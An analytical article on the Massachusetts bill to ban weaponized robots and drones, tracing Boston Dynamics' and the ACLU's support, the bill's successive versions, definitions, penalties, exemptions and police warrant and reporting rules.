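# Boston Dynamics and the Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots

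## The bill's backers and their reasons

In September 2023 Representative Lindsay Sabadosa of Northampton and Senator Michael Moore of Millbury, both Democrats, filed a bill in the Massachusetts legislature to ban robots and drones that carry weapons and to regulate how police use robots. Moore's copy, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to ensure the responsible use of advanced robotic technologies* (2023), is dated 12 September. The bill has been rewritten several times since. The House passed one version in May 2026, and in July the Senate attached another to an economic development bill, which then headed for negotiations with the House, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). As of early December 2026, there were no reports that it had become law.

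The bill's most active corporate supporter is Boston Dynamics, a robot maker in Waltham, Massachusetts. A professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his graduate students founded the company more than 30 years ago, and it now employs over 1,100 people. Its chief legal officer, Jason Fiorillo, gave those figures to a congressional subcommittee in *Testimony of Jason Fiorillo* (2026). The company's doglike, four-legged robot, Spot, starts at about $100,000 and often checks machinery or looks for gas leaks without a human at the controls, Bloomberg (2025) reported. Police bomb squads use it too. The bill's main civil rights supporter is the ACLU of Massachusetts, the state affiliate of the American Civil Liberties Union. The Massachusetts affiliate had publicly criticized a police trial of Spot four years before it and Boston Dynamics backed the bill.

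### The 2022 pledge

On 6 October 2022, eleven months before the bill was filed, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published an open letter pledging not to weaponize general-purpose robots. These are mobile robots, such as Spot, that are sold for many uses and not designed as weapons. The companies were responding to a series of online videos in which people had strapped guns to legged robots. Crowe (2022), in *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots*, reprinted the text and noted that some of the videos explained how to do the conversion, and that some of the robots in them came from companies that signed the letter.

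The six companies promised not to weaponize their robots or the software behind them, and not to support others in doing so. They also promised to review customers' intended uses "when possible" and to explore technical features that might reduce the risk. They wrote that they did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and uphold their laws. The bill has similar exceptions for the military and for some police work.

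A promise like this binds only the companies that make it, not customers who buy a robot and mount a rifle on it. Military Times (2022) pointed to a video from that July of a four-legged robot firing a weapon. Unitree, which made the robot, signed the letter three months later. Companies that never signed aren't bound either. In June 2023, a firm called Throwflame opened a waiting list for the Thermonator, a robot dog with a flamethrower. Gizmodo's *Massachusetts Wants to Ban Gun-Wielding Robots* quoted the firm's response to the bill, that only "a good robot with a weapon" will stop a bad one.

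In 2019, Boston Dynamics' leases for Spot also forbade uses that would "physically harm or intimidate people". A company vice president told WBUR that it preferred leasing to selling partly because it could take a robot back from a customer who broke the terms (*Mass. State Police Tested Out Boston Dynamics' Spot The Robot Dog*, 2019). That is a real sanction, but the company can use it only against its own customers, and only once it learns of a violation. In the 2022 letter, the signers conceded that their commitment alone "is not enough" and asked policymakers to prohibit misuse.

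### The company's argument from trust

Boston Dynamics argues for a ban mainly because it wants the public to trust robots. People buy commercial robots, arm them and post videos of them. The company says these videos make the public afraid of all robots, including the unarmed ones in factories and power plants. Its business depends on wide acceptance, which it does not expect from a public that distrusts robots. Manufacturers cannot stop a determined buyer from arming a robot, so the company argues that a law is needed. Robert Playter, then the chief executive, told Axios that the public "needs to know they can trust it", and that this requires policy against "bad actors" (*Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots*, 2022). When the legislators filed the bill, Brendan Schulman, the company's vice president of policy and government relations, said in the ACLU of Massachusetts announcement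 that "makeshift efforts to weaponize general purpose robots threaten public trust".

Armed commercial robots exist. Kelly Peterson, a compliance lawyer at Boston Dynamics, told legislators in 2025 about people mounting machine guns on robot dogs and selling robots with flamethrowers. But Cristantiello (2023), in *Mass. may outlaw attaching guns to robots*, reported that some clips of armed Boston Dynamics robots had proved false, though Schulman said the company knew of buyers who had armed their machines. Other clips show machines made to look like Spot, according to The Boston Globe's *Mass. bill proposed to ban sales and operation of weaponized robots* (2023). A ban on armed robots would do little about faked footage, which presumably frightens people just as much.

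The link between fear and lost business is harder to show, and nobody on the company's side has offered a measurement of it. The nearest thing to a test case is New York, where in 2021 police ended a contract for Spot early after the robot appeared beside officers outside public housing. That suggests public unease can lose the company a customer, but the robot was unarmed and the unease was about policing. If that case is typical, the parts of the bill that deal with police may matter more for trust than the weapons ban.

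### The ACLU's argument and the State Police trial

The ACLU of Massachusetts became involved in the subject through police use of robots. In 2019 it asked the Massachusetts State Police for records on robots and learned that the force's bomb squad had borrowed Spot from Boston Dynamics for three months, from August to November. WBUR, which reviewed the documents, reported that the State Police was the first law enforcement agency in the country to use the robot. The force said that, besides testing Spot, it had used it in two incidents as a "mobile remote observation device" to look at suspicious objects and dangerous places, and that it had never put a weapon on any of its robots.

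The records request had turned up no policy on the use of robots, and the State Police did not say whether it had one. Kade Crockford, who directs the Technology for Liberty program at the ACLU of Massachusetts, told WBUR that too little was known about how the force used the machine, and that the technology that could go with it allowed surveillance and possibly weapons. Police in Dallas had already used a robot to kill in 2016, when a bomb disposal robot carried the explosives that killed a sniper. Crockford wanted a state law to set "a floor of protection" against misuse by government, and called Boston Dynamics' terms of service agreement "just insufficient". The ACLU was asking for legislation almost three years before the robot makers did.

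Thor Eells, who headed the National Tactical Officers Association, disagreed that legislation was needed. He told WBUR that police who want to send a robot into a house already have to meet the same legal standard as for sending an officer, and that the courts enforce it. He describes the principle fairly, but courts rule on a technology after police have started using it, as the Supreme Court did in 2012 with GPS trackers on suspects' cars, and a statute can settle the matter sooner.

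By 2023 Crockford's public case covered private misuse as well. "Weaponized robots pose an unacceptable threat to our safety and basic rights," Crockford said when the bill was filed. This argument does not depend on the company's premise about trust. An armed robot can injure or intimidate someone whether or not the public likes robots, and a police robot can intrude on a home without being armed. Still, the two organizations borrow from each other. The ACLU of Massachusetts' *Responsible Robotics Act*, a fact sheet for the bill, mentions both the state's lead in the industry and strengthening public confidence in robotics.

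Legislators later supported the safety argument with cases much more serious than a stunt video. Athol Daily News (2026) reported that before the 2026 House vote, Representative Michael Day, chairman of the Judiciary Committee, cited a Tennessee man arrested in November 2024 as he prepared to attack an energy substation with a drone bomb, and an Arizona teenager sentenced to prison for planning to explode a drone at a Phoenix pride parade. The authorities could already act in both cases, which makes them better evidence of the danger than of a gap in the law.

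### Is the company protecting its market?

Boston Dynamics has an obvious commercial interest in the bill. *Killer Robots Targeted in Statehouses From Boston to Sacramento* (Bloomberg Government, 2024) described manufacturers' support for such bans as part of a "public-relations battle" with people who post videos of homemade armed robots. The ban would also cost the company little, because it does not sell armed robots and the bill's exceptions protect much of its government work. Fiorillo testified that the Department of Homeland Security, federal law enforcement and American and allied militaries use the company's robots for tasks such as investigating improvised bombs and guarding perimeters. *ICE Plans To Buy Massachusetts-Made Robot Dogs For Immigration Raids* (Joyce, 2026) reported that the federal immigration agency would spend up to $2 million on the company's robots.

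A more serious charge would be that Boston Dynamics wants the law in order to hold back competitors. Its robot Spot dominated the market for research robots from 2020 to 2022, Fiorillo said, but then cheaper Chinese machines took over. American police departments are also starting to buy Chinese robot dogs.

The bill would do little to protect Boston Dynamics from Chinese competitors. Its ban depends on whether a robot carries a weapon, regardless of the maker's nationality or size. Unitree, one of the Chinese rivals Fiorillo named, could keep selling unarmed robots in Massachusetts at its usual prices, and it had signed the same pledge as Boston Dynamics in 2022. In Fiorillo's testimony, Boston Dynamics openly asked Congress for help against Chinese competition. Sabadosa has said that companies sent thank-you notes about the bill and no objections. The firms that would lose sales are those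 that sell armed robots, such as Throwflame. The remaining objection is that Boston Dynamics wants to protect its products' reputation, which the company has said all along.

Other parts of the industry support the bill for similar reasons. MassRobotics, which houses and promotes robotics startups, says clear rules help new companies. Its vice president, Micaelah Morrill, told NBC10 Boston that it is "really helpful when you're designing your product" to know what requirements a robot will have to meet (*Mass. lawmakers looking to set limits on robotic weapons technology*). The Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI), the trade association for drones and robots, praised the bill for promoting public acceptance while leaving room for military and police missions.

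### Lobbying and authorship

Boston Dynamics has worked in support of the bill since before it was filed. Schulman testified in favor of it before the Joint Committee on the Judiciary on 21 November 2023, alongside the industry groups MassRobotics and AUVSI (MassRobotics, 2023). Peterson spoke for the company at the next hearing, on 15 July 2025, where both groups testified again (Wessling, 2025).

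The company also brought Spot to the State House, first in the spring of 2024, when Madison Rogers of WBZ NewsRadio heard Schulman say that the bill was aimed at "reckless conduct by people who really have no business weaponizing a robot". Spot returned on 18 June 2025 for an exhibition that Sabadosa and Moore hosted. According to the notice from Senator Michael Moore (2025), the exhibition was meant to promote the state's robotics industry and draw attention to the bill. Other exhibits included a machine that cooks eggs and a robot that signs for people who are deaf and blind. In July 2026, as the Senate took up its economic development bill, Boston Dynamics and MassRobotics startups held another showcase at the State House, according to MassRobotics (2026).

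It is less clear how much of the text the company wrote. Boston Dynamics says it worked with the sponsors, civil rights advocates and industry leaders "to help develop" the legislation. Moore said in 2023 that he had worked with Sabadosa, the ACLU of Massachusetts, Boston Dynamics and many others. Accounts differ somewhat on who began it. Crockford credited the two legislators with identifying the danger and bringing industry and advocates together. Sabadosa told TechCrunch that Boston Dynamics "sought us out" and was "leading the charge", in an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *Massachusetts Lawmakers Mull 'Killer Robot' Bill*. Both accounts can be true if the company approached the legislators, who then assembled the coalition.

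MassRobotics once loosely called Boston Dynamics the bill's "lead sponsor", but the sponsors are Sabadosa and Moore. These statements don't show who wrote any particular clause. The company's part in the later versions is even harder to trace, because committee members contributed to them and the version the House passed in 2026 also drew on a separate bill by Representative Michael Finn of West Springfield.

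### Sessions, redrafts and the four versions

A Massachusetts bill lapses if it has not become law by the end of the two-year legislative session, and its sponsors have to file it again. Sabadosa and Moore refiled theirs for the 2025–2026 session as House No. 1978 and Senate No. 1208, under the original title.

A committee may also replace the text of a bill with its own, and the replacement gets a new number. The Massachusetts Legislature page for Sabadosa's 2023 bill ends this way, with an entry of 10 July 2024 that refers readers to a "new draft". A statement about "the bill" can therefore be right about one version and wrong about another. Four versions matter most:

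- The 2023 text is the bill as Sabadosa and Moore filed it on 12 September 2023, House No. 4103 and Senate No. 2483.
- The 2024 redraft is House No. 4832, the Judiciary Committee's rewrite of July 2024, with the new title *An Act relative to civil rights and technology*.
- The 2026 House bill is House No. 5444, which has the same title as the redraft and which the House passed on 20 May 2026.
- The 2026 Senate amendment is Amendment 118, "Responsible Robotics", which the Senate added to its economic development bill in July 2026.

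## What the ban would prohibit

All four versions of the bill would prohibit the same three things: making, selling or operating a robot that carries a weapon, using a robot to threaten or criminally harass a person, and using a robot to physically restrain a person. The last two prohibitions apply even if the robot is unarmed. The versions differ on which machines count as robots, on whether owning an armed one is an offense, and most of all on punishment, which went from a fine in 2023 to a mandatory prison term in the 2026 House bill.

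### What counts as a robot

The 2023 text defines ground machines and aircraft separately. In Sabadosa's copy, which the Massachusetts Legislature published as House No. 4103, a "robotic device" is a mechanical device capable of "locomotion, navigation, or movement on the ground" that operates at a distance from its operator or supervisor. It may follow commands, respond to data from its sensors, or both. An "uncrewed aircraft" is one that flies with no possibility of direct intervention by a person on board. All three prohibitions apply to both kinds of machine, but the 2023 rules on police warrants and public records cover only robotic devices, not drones.

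The Massachusetts Legislature's 2024 redraft, *An Act relative to civil rights and technology*, merged the two definitions, and every later version has kept the change. A robotic device is now anything "capable of locomotion, navigation, movement or flight" that works remotely, again by command, sensor data or both. The definition expressly includes drones, so the police rules now cover them too. It also covers remote-controlled boats, which the 2023 text arguably missed because they move neither on the ground nor in the air.

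Neither definition has a minimum size, price or level of sophistication. A remote-controlled toy car and a driverless taxi both qualify, as does Spot. This breadth makes sense for armed machines, since a cheap drone can carry a grenade. But it also means the rules on threats, harassment and restraint cover many devices that few people would call robots.

### What counts as a weapon

Apart from small differences in wording, every version treats a device as a weapon if it is "designed to threaten or cause" a person's death, physical injury or incapacitation, and then gives examples. The 2023 version lists stun guns, machine guns and other firearms, explosive devices, weaponized lasers, chemical agents or irritants, and "kinetic impact projectiles", which usually means rubber bullets and similar rounds.

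The bill's list of weapons dropped stun guns and machine guns in 2024. The ban would probably still cover both, because the list only gives examples. A machine gun is a firearm in the ordinary sense, and a stun gun fits the general definition because its purpose is to incapacitate people.

It is less clear whether the ban would cover flamethrowers. Sabadosa's January 2025 refiling, House No. 1978 on the Massachusetts Legislature website, added them to the examples. The Judiciary Committee removed them that October in its next redraft, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2025), and neither 2026 version includes them.

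The definition depends on a device's purpose, which may differ from how its owner uses it. On the more natural reading, the device has to threaten death, incapacitation or injury, so a Halloween mask on a robot dog is not a weapon, though a realistic replica gun might be. Lowering the Bar, a legal humor blog, went too far when it summed up the 2023 wording as "if it's designed to be scary, a robot can't have it". The wording may instead cover too little, because someone who tapes a kitchen knife to a drone can argue that knives are for cutting food. A prosecutor would have to answer that the knife and its mounting together make a new device whose purpose is to injure.

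The 2026 Senate amendment, printed in full in the Massachusetts Senate's *Journal of the Senate* (2026), defines disrupters, the devices that bomb squads mount on their robots to disable explosives, and excludes them from the meaning of "weapon". The earlier versions mention disrupters without defining them or specifying whether they are weapons.

### Armed robots

The 2023 text would make it illegal to "manufacture, modify, sell, transfer, or operate" an armed robot or drone. The 2024 redraft added possession, so prosecutors would no longer need to prove who mounted the weapon or that anyone had operated the device. They could also charge a Massachusetts buyer even if the seller was in another state. When the House passed its bill, Representative Day, the Judiciary Committee chairman, said in a statement published by Winchester News (2026) that it "prohibits the possession of drones and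 robots equipped to harm others". The legal test is a little narrower, because the device has to carry a weapon.

The bill would make it an offense to arm a robot, or to sell, keep or operate one that has been armed. A company that sells an unarmed robot would not violate the ban if the customer later arms it, and neither would a shop that sells the customer the gun, at least under this bill. This rule is convenient for Boston Dynamics, but it is hard to see how a fair rule could hold a manufacturer liable for a modification it had forbidden.

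The later drafts also moved the word "knowingly" from the penalty to the ban itself. The 2023 text and the 2024 redraft made it unlawful to make or sell an armed robot whatever the person knew, but penalized only knowing violations. Under the 2026 House bill, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026), a person must act knowingly to violate the ban, and the same is true under the Senate amendment. A courier who delivers a crate without realizing that it contains an armed drone would not be in violation.

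The 2023 text and the 2024 redraft applied the weapons ban to any person "whether or not acting under color of law", that is, with or without government authority. Both 2026 versions keep this phrase for threats, harassment and restraint but drop it from the weapons ban. The weapons ban still appears to cover police, because both versions give them a specific exception for bomb disposal and a few other uses, which they would not need if the ban did not apply to them. However, a police department could argue that dropping the phrase exempts its officers.

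### Threats, harassment and restraint

Criminal harassment and threatening to commit a crime are already offenses in Massachusetts. The bill would create a separate offense for committing either with a robot. Someone who maliciously flies an unarmed drone at a neighbor's bedroom window night after night could be guilty of it. A single annoying flight would not be enough, because criminal harassment requires a pattern of acts aimed at a particular person. The 2023 text cites both existing statutes by number. Both 2026 versions omit the citation to the threats statute and prohibit using a robot to "threaten to commit a crime", which courts would probably read the same way.

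The rule on restraint is less clear, because it does not rest on an existing crime and no version defines "restrain". It requires neither injury nor malice, and it covers attempts. It also applies to police, whose exception allows armed robots for certain purposes but does not cover restraint. An officer who used an unarmed robot to pin down a fleeing suspect would therefore break the law. There is also no exception for consent or medical care, so read literally, the rule would cover a machine that holds a patient still during treatment while its operator sits in the next room. A court is unlikely to go that far, but the drafters could have excluded such cases in a few words.

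None of the three prohibitions covers simply hitting someone with an unarmed robot, so that would be left to ordinary assault law. A person who drives a 70-pound robot into a stranger has not mounted a weapon on it and may not have threatened, harassed or restrained anyone.

### Hard cases

No court has interpreted any of these drafts, so the answers below are interpretations of the wording and a judge could disagree with them.

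The ban might not cover a robot dog sold with a flamethrower for clearing land. The machine is a robotic device, but a tool for burning brush is not designed to hurt people. A defense lawyer could also argue that legislators removed flamethrowers from the bill's list to keep them legal. A prosecutor could reply that the list was never complete, and could quote Throwflame's own remark about "a good robot with a weapon". The doubt is awkward for the bill's supporters because, as Wessling reported, Peterson of Boston Dynamics assured legislators in July 2025 that the bill dealt with flamethrower robots. Sabadosa's version listed flamethrowers at the time. Restoring them to the list would settle whether the ban covers them.

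The ban would cover a drone carrying pepper spray, even if the owner wants the spray only for self-defense, because every version of the bill lists chemical irritants. A crop-spraying drone may also carry chemicals that can hurt people, but it should fall outside the general definition because its purpose is not to injure people.

It is less clear whether the ban would cover paintball guns. Gizmodo's 2023 article on the bill noted that Boston Dynamics has spoken out against pranksters who put one on Spot. A paintball strikes its target, so it could count as a kinetic impact projectile. But manufacturers design paintball guns to mark willing players in a game, and a court that started from the general definition might well find that they are not weapons. In that case, the ban would not cover one of the best-known stunts with Spot.

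A remote-controlled gun on a fixed mount is probably outside the ban under both the 2023 text and the later definition, although it may be just as dangerous as the same gun on wheels. The 2023 text requires movement on the ground. The later definition requires only "movement", and a mount that swivels to aim does move, but the neighboring words, "locomotion", "navigation" and "flight", suggest that the machine has to be able to travel. If any moving part were enough, an automatic parking gate would also be a robotic device, since it responds to a sensor and its supervisor is elsewhere. Courts also tend to resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor.

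If a store parks a security robot in front of the only exit to keep a suspected shoplifter inside, the store is confining that person, and a court could easily call that physical restraint even if the robot never touches anyone. The case is much weaker if there is another way out or if the robot is only keeping people from coming in. A delivery robot that breaks down in a doorway would not count under the 2026 versions, because nobody is "knowingly" using it to restrain anyone.

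Robots in combat contests carry saws, hammers and spinning blades. Competitors call these weapons but build them to wreck other robots, not to injure people, so the general definition probably doesn't cover them. The drafters may have been less sure, because from 2024 on the bill allows waivers for educational or entertainment purposes. An organizer who relied on the definition alone would risk a penalty.

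### From fines to prison

Under the 2023 text, anyone who knowingly violated any of the three prohibitions would be fined $5,000 to $25,000, on top of any penalty under other laws. The state attorney general could also sue violators under the consumer protection law. The 2024 redraft removed the attorney general's power to sue and replaced the fine for armed robots with prison time. It also combined the bill with Representative Finn's proposal on penalties for misusing drones, which may partly explain these changes.

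The table compares the four versions. A house of correction is a county facility for shorter sentences.

| | 2023 text | 2024 redraft | 2026 House bill | 2026 Senate amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed robot, first offense | Fine of $5,000 to $25,000 | 2½ to 5 years in state prison, or 18 months to 2½ years in a house of correction | Same range as 2024, with at least 18 months served | Up to 5 years in state prison, or up to 2½ years in a house of correction |
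| Armed robot, repeat offenses | Same fine | 5 to 7 years for the second, 7 to 10 for the third, 10 to 15 for the fourth | Same as 2024, with the top range also for any later offense | Up to 7 years for the second, 10 for the third, 15 for the fourth or later |
| Threats, harassment or restraint, first offense | Same fine | Up to 2½ years in a house of correction, a fine of up to $1,000, or both | Same as 2024 | Same as 2024 |
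| Threats, harassment or restraint, repeat offenses | Same fine | Up to 2½ years in a house of correction or 10 years in state prison, a fine of up to $15,000, or both | Same as 2024 | Same as 2024 |
| Lawsuits by individuals | Yes, with fixed and punitive damages | Yes, without fixed or punitive damages | Same as 2024 | No provision |

The requirement to serve at least 18 months first appeared in the October 2025 redraft. The 2026 House bill would rule out a suspended sentence, probation or parole until the defendant had served that time. The court also could not continue the case without a finding, a common Massachusetts outcome in which a defendant who stays out of trouble avoids a conviction. The October redraft would have let prison officials briefly release an inmate for a relative's funeral or emergency medical care, but the House bill omits this exception.

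These penalties follow, almost word for word, the state's penalties for carrying a gun illegally, which are in section 10 of chapter 269 of the General Laws. The House bill would put the new offense in the same chapter. The comparison with illegal guns is reasonable for a robot with a rifle but less so for a drone with pepper spray, whose owner would face the same 18-month minimum as someone who had built a flying bomb. A mandatory minimum also makes the unclear definitions matter more. A hobbyist who wrongly guessed that a paintball gun was allowed risked a fine of at least $5,000 under the 2023 text, but under the House bill would go to jail for at least 18 months, because the judge could not impose a shorter sentence.

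The Senate amendment removes that problem by setting maximum terms and no minimum. The Senate's summary, in Will Brownsberger's *Economic Development Bill* (2026), lists a penalty of up to five years in prison for violations. That is correct for a first offense with an armed robot, but a repeat offender could get 15 years, and a first offense of harassment or restraint carries at most 2½ years.

None of the later versions sets a minimum term for threats, harassment or restraint. Somewhat oddly, both 2026 versions set a higher maximum for a second offense of restraining someone with an unarmed robot (ten years in state prison) than for a second offense with an armed robot (seven years).

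Neither the ACLU of Massachusetts nor Boston Dynamics appears to have commented publicly on the change from fines to prison terms. The ACLU of Massachusetts's April 2024 fact sheet, which predates the prison terms, describes the prohibitions but not the penalties. Sabadosa's version of the bill included prison terms by the July 2025 hearing, but press coverage of Peterson's testimony does not mention sentencing. The ACLU's silence is more surprising than Boston Dynamics's because the national organization has long opposed mandatory minimum sentences.

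### Lawsuits by individuals

The 2023 text would let anyone who alleged harm from a violation sue the person or agency responsible. A plaintiff who won could receive $500 to $2,000 in liquidated damages without proving the size of the loss. The court could add punitive damages and an injunction, and would have to award attorney's fees.

The 2024 redraft and the 2026 House bill keep the right to sue, injunctions and attorney's fees, but leave out liquidated and punitive damages. The omission matters most for harassment and restraint. A person whom a robot has followed for a week, or penned in a room for ten minutes, may be badly frightened but lose no money. Without liquidated damages, which are a set amount, that person would have to argue over what the fright was worth. Attorney's fees still help, because a lawyer can take a small case and expect to be paid if it succeeds.

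*Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026), published by the law firm Mintz on 20 July, describes the House bill as combining public enforcement with private remedies. The amendment the Senate took up on 22 July has no private right of action. Victims could still sue under ordinary injury law, but without the House bill's guarantee of attorney's fees. The Senate's journal records no remarks on the amendment, so it does not explain why the Senate dropped the private right of action and the minimum sentences. House and Senate negotiators could still restore both. They can keep working on the economic development bill until 5 January 2027, according to *Senate Economic Development Bond Bill Summary* (2026) from MAPC, Greater Boston's regional planning agency.

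## Exemptions and rules for police

Every version of the ban exempts military work, organizations that obtain a waiver and certain police uses. The bill also sets rules on when police need a warrant to use a robot and what they must report afterward. The House narrowed those rules sharply in 2026.

### Military and industry

The 2023 text of the bill exempts defense companies for robots they develop or produce under a Department of Defense contract. It also lets the state attorney general grant waivers to defense companies for work outside such contracts, and to robotics companies for testing technology that stops people from arming robots. For example, Boston Dynamics might need a waiver to test whether Spot's software can detect a rifle on the robot's back.

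The 2023 text has no exemption for the military itself. The Legislature's 2024 redraft exempted the Department of Defense and the Massachusetts National Guard and added waivers for education and entertainment, and the 2026 House bill keeps all of these. Both drafts require the attorney general to write rules for waivers but give no criteria for granting them, so it is hard to predict how easily a film crew or a robotics class would get one. A similar California bill exempted robot competitions, film props and university research outright, although competitors still could not use firearms, according to CalMatters' *AB 2681* (2024).

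These exemptions would let the largest makers of armed robots keep building them, so the bill would not rid the state of such machines. A Massachusetts contractor could build a robot with a machine gun for the Army, while a hobbyist who built the same robot at home would face prison.

The bill's backers have the narrower aim of stopping people from arming robots without strict oversight. Kelly Peterson of Boston Dynamics told legislators in 2025 that the industry did not want to see armed devices "in the hands of consumers", Wessling reported. In the 2023 ACLU of Massachusetts announcement, Senator Moore said the bill would ban weaponization "by those without strict oversight". The Pentagon oversees what defense contractors build, but nobody oversees individuals who arm robots at home.

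Federal law overrides state law, so Massachusetts cannot forbid the Army to use its weapons, and the exemption for the Department of Defense mostly repeats what a court would hold anyway. But the state could forbid its own National Guard to bring armed robots to a riot, because the governor commands the Guard unless the president calls it into federal service. The 2023 text arguably did this, but the later drafts dropped that limit.

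The exemption for contractors covers only robots within the scope of a Defense Department contract. A company with such a contract would still need a waiver to build an armed robot for the Department of Homeland Security or an allied army, and it could not simply sell one to a private security firm.

The California Senate Committee on Public Safety warned in *Weapons* (2024), its analysis of the California bill, that exempting only current contractors could keep new companies out of the defense business. California legislators then extended the exemption to companies seeking a contract. In Massachusetts, a startup would have to ask for a waiver as a "defense industrial company", a term which the 2023 text, the 2024 redraft and the House bill all leave undefined. Sabadosa proposed a definition in the Massachusetts House of Representatives' *Amendment #248 to H4789*, but it covered only companies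 that already had a Defense Department contract.

### What police could do with an armed robot

News reports have sometimes said that the bill exempts police. The Greenfield Recorder reported in May 2026 that the House bill would "exempt law enforcement agencies from the proposed new law". A House press release, the Massachusetts House of Representatives' *House Passes Judiciary, Public Health and Transportation Bills* (2026), mentioned "exemptions for law enforcement agencies", which is accurate but easy to misread. The House bill, as the Massachusetts Legislature published it, lets police possess or operate an armed robot for only three purposes:

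- to destroy, defuse or dispose of explosives or suspected explosives
- to destroy property when there is an imminent threat of death or serious bodily injury
- to develop, test or train for permitted uses

The 2023 text is similar, but it covers "government officials" in general, allows the destruction of property only under a deadly threat, and allows training only for bomb disposal.

The House bill's training clause appears to contain a mistake. It permits training for the uses in "clauses (ii) and (iii)", but clause (iii) is the training clause itself. The drafters presumably meant (i) and (ii), which cover bomb disposal and the destruction of property. Read literally, the bill would let a bomb squad use an armed robot on a real bomb but not practice with one. The same wording is in the 2024 redraft and in the committee draft that the Massachusetts Legislature published in October 2025.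 A court would probably read the clause as the drafters intended, but correcting the numerals would be safer.

The police exception also doesn't match the ban, because it covers only possessing and operating armed robots, while the ban covers making, modifying and selling them. An officer who straps an explosive charge to a robot has arguably modified it, and a company that sells police a ready-armed robot has no exception. The 2024 redraft let police operate an armed robot but not possess one.

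If a gunman were holding hostages in a locked apartment, police could send in an unarmed robot with a camera or a telephone, because the weapons ban would not apply. They could also have a robot blow the door open, because the bill allows robots to destroy property when lives are at immediate risk. They could not have the robot shoot the gunman or set off a bomb beside him, because that exemption does not cover killing a person. The robot also could not release tear gas, which counts as a weapon in every version of the bill. Officers could still shoot him or fire the gas themselves, since the bill limits only what they do with robots.

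It is less clear whether police could use the charge if the gunman is standing behind the door when it goes off. The House bill permits an armed robot "for the destruction of property", which suggests that legality depends on the officers' purpose. The charge would probably be legal only if they chose it to open the door rather than to kill him.

A gunman wearing an explosive vest would be an even harder case. The House bill lets police use a robot to destroy explosives and makes no exception for explosives that someone is wearing. The 2023 text would have helped because it required any state rules on robots with disrupters to aim to prevent injury to people. The 2024 redraft and the House bill omit that requirement. But the House bill requires the secretary of public safety to write rules on permitted police uses, and those rules could address the problem.

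### The Dallas case

American police have killed someone with a robot in circumstances much like these. On the night of 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson opened fire on officers at a protest in Dallas, killing five and wounding seven. Police cornered him in a building. After hours of gunfire and negotiation, the police chief, David Brown, asked for a plan that would not endanger more officers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Apparent First in U.S. Law Enforcement Use of Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, officers put a pound of C-4 explosive on a remote-controlled bomb disposal robot, placed the charge behind a wall next to Johnson and detonated it. Experts quoted in PBS's *Robot-delivered lethal explosive in Dallas police standoff was a first, experts say* (2016) called the tactic unprecedented.

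The Massachusetts bill would almost certainly forbid this. The officers' stated aim was to "take the sniper out", although a police department might point out that the charge also destroyed a wall. The robot was not there to dispose of explosives, although Johnson had told police that they would find some. The California committee's analysis of that state's bill, which had a nearly identical police exception, said that the bill would prohibit armed police robots in "situations like the one in Dallas".

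Police could also argue that the House bill's weapons ban does not apply to them, because it drops the phrase "whether or not acting under color of law" and courts often read "person" in a statute to exclude government bodies. The bill's list of permitted police uses makes that argument weak, but restoring the phrase would remove the doubt.

An officer who used a robot to kill could also plead necessity, the defense that breaking the law prevented a greater harm. Massachusetts courts reject that defense when the legislature has already deliberately chosen between the harms, and a prosecutor could argue that it did so when it wrote the list.

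It is harder to say whether the law should forbid what Dallas police did. Some experts told the Congressional Research Service that if police may lawfully kill a person who is shooting at them, the means hardly matters, and they compared the robot to a sniper's rifle. Others worried that officers would use force more readily from a distance. That concern applies less to Dallas, where police had negotiated for hours and five officers were dead, than to later, less desperate cases. The usual reason for police to kill quickly is that an officer is in the line of fire. If only a robot is at risk, they can often wait, although waiting may endanger hostages.

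### Warrants and reports

None of the House drafts would require a warrant every time police use a robot. Under the 2023 text, police would need a warrant to send a robot onto private property if an officer would need one to enter. They would also need one for surveillance or location tracking by robot if the law requires one when an officer or another technology does the same thing. The usual exceptions would therefore apply, so police could send a robot into a house without a warrant if the owner consented or someone inside was in immediate danger. Moore's summary of his refiled bill, on the Massachusetts Legislature website, mentions the exception for emergencies.

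This rule would make clear that sending in a robot counts as entering, but it would not otherwise expand privacy rights. In 1986, for example, the Supreme Court held that police did not need a warrant to look into a fenced backyard from a plane at 1,000 feet. Police could argue that they do not need one to fly a drone over the same yard either.

The kinds of machine the rule covers have changed twice. The 2023 rule covers only ground robots, not police drones. The 2024 redraft and the October 2025 draft cover drones too. On 19 May 2026, the day before the House vote, the House Ways and Means Committee reported a new text that limits the rule to devices "equipped or mounted with a weapon or disrupter technology".

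That change leaves out ordinary surveillance, the most likely police use of a robot or drone. An officer who flies an unarmed drone up to a bedroom window, or walks an unarmed Spot through someone's house, would not violate the House bill's warrant rule. The federal and state constitutions would still restrict such searches, but courts would have to decide how case by case, as they do now.

The remaining part of the surveillance rule covers very little. Police already may not use an armed robot for surveillance, because surveillance is not one of their three permitted purposes. The rule would matter mainly for a bomb squad's robot with a disrupter attached, if a disrupter does not count as a weapon. Even then, the squad could avoid the rule by removing the disrupter.

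The draft that Representative Day's committee approved in October required police to get a warrant to send a drone or robot into any situation where they would need a warrant to enter in person. The text before the House does not require one in all of those situations, but public descriptions of the bill have missed this difference. Athol Daily News reported that Day said the House bill included the October requirement, and the newspaper described the rule in similarly broad terms.

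The bill's 2023 text makes information about police use of ground robots subject to the public records law, so someone would have to request it. The 2024 redraft requires every police agency to report each use of a robot or drone to the state every quarter. The report must give the date and time, the target and objective, whether the device was armed, the permitted reason for using it and whether police had a warrant. The state would publish the information once a year. The House bill keeps the same list but narrows the requirement to devices with a weapon or disrupter.

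The 2024 redraft would have required the State Police to report both incidents in which they used Spot during their 2019 trial, while the House bill would require reports only if the robot was carrying a disrupter. The same difference applies to a drone that films a protest in a public park. Police would probably not need a warrant for that under any of the drafts, so a public report might be the only way for the protesters to learn of it. Reporting every flight would be tedious for a department that uses drones daily, but the House could have asked for monthly totals instead of exempting unarmed devices from reporting.

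These rules would not apply to federal agents. The House bill uses a state definition of "law enforcement agency" that covers state and local police, so the federal immigration agency would not need a warrant under the bill to use the robot dogs it planned to buy, even if they were armed.

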